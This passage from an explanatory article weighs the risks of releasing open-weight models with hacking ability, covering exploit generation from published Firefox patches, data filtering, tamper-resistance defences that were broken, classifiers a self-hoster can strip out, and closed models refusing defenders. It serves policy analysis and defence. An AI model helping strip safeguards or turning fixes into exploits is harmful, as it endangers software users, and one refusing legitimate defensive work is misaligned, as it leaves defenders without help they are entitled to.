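On that test, the restriction on Mythos Preview therefore delayed access to similar capabilities by less than five months. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in portraying open ones as dangerous, but Irregular also called its results for GLM-5.3 the strongest it had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attacks. Irregular first saw similar progress from a closed model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, which suggests that open models are about eight months behind.

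Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix security bugs in its Firefox browser. It fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Four months at the April pace would produce nearly 1,700 fixes instead of 120, although the pace would probably slow as the easier bugs ran out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* partly credits better techniques for directing the models, so access alone would not have achieved as much.

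A repair also has to reach users in time. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before they release the update that contains them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the delay to find thousands of flaws but deliver the fixes slowly may be showing attackers which flaws to try. The delay is most useful to organisations that also shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it.

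Many organisations can't do what Mozilla did. jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with getting many flaws fixed before open models could find them, but notes that both have since become paid products. A hospital that depends on old equipment may be unable to install some updates. It could still use the months to isolate that equipment from the internet and test its backups.

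None of these estimates applies to biological weapons. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. A delay of a few months would also help less in biology, where developing a vaccine or screening DNA orders takes much longer than fixing code.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who wants to publish weights safely can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which text about dangerous biology had been filtered. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected by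 earlier methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, which is a serious limit of the method. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who don't know what to look for, and is less useful against someone who already has the right papers and wants a capable assistant to interpret them.

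The models in the experiment were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, and the experiment can't rule out that a larger model could work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because exploiting a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing one. Filtering also requires a developer willing to do it, and Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws.

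Training a model to resist alteration, another defence, leaves the knowledge in place but tries to make harmful retraining either fail or ruin the model. A developer could add this protection to a finished model without the cost of retraining it from scratch, but the protection has not lasted. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on using deception to protect open models, cites an independent attack that broke two of these methods, TAR and SEAM. The cited paper describes such defences as susceptible to simple attacks.

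A company that hosts an open model can still put classifiers around it. In July 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier for this purpose. It can help a business stop customers from misusing its chatbot, but a determined user who runs the model themselves can leave the classifier out.

### For and against releasing the weights

Open models have advantages for honest users that hosted models can't easily match. The UK institute points out that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to a particular task, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including the institute's own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the institute's simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated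 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Z.ai argues that defenders need open tools because attackers will have them anyway. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face's experience in July is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them.

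Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Developers also can't recall weights once they have released them. Anthropic could add a classifier after the Fable 5 jailbreak, but Z.ai could not do that for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Z.ai acknowledges that it can't control how people modify or use the model after release.

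The two sides disagree mainly about how much defenders gain from an open model that they couldn't get from a closed one. If closed models refuse the people who repair hospitals' computers, an open release gives those people something they lack, so these refusals strengthen the case for open release. If the same people can get verified access to a stronger closed model, the release mostly helps attackers who could not pass the checks. However, a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may find it hard to qualify for that access or pay for it.

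The danger from a release also depends on what people can already download. The first open model that can write browser exploits helps attackers far more than the tenth. Restraint by one developer is therefore less effective, because a rival may soon release a comparable model. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models did not cover open ones at the time. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

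When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights, saying it would release them in two weeks after testing and strengthening the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners controlled access. Two weeks adds only about 7 to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. Holding the weights back for several months would have given software makers much more time to check their own code with the model, but Z.ai would have risked a competitor publishing something similar first.
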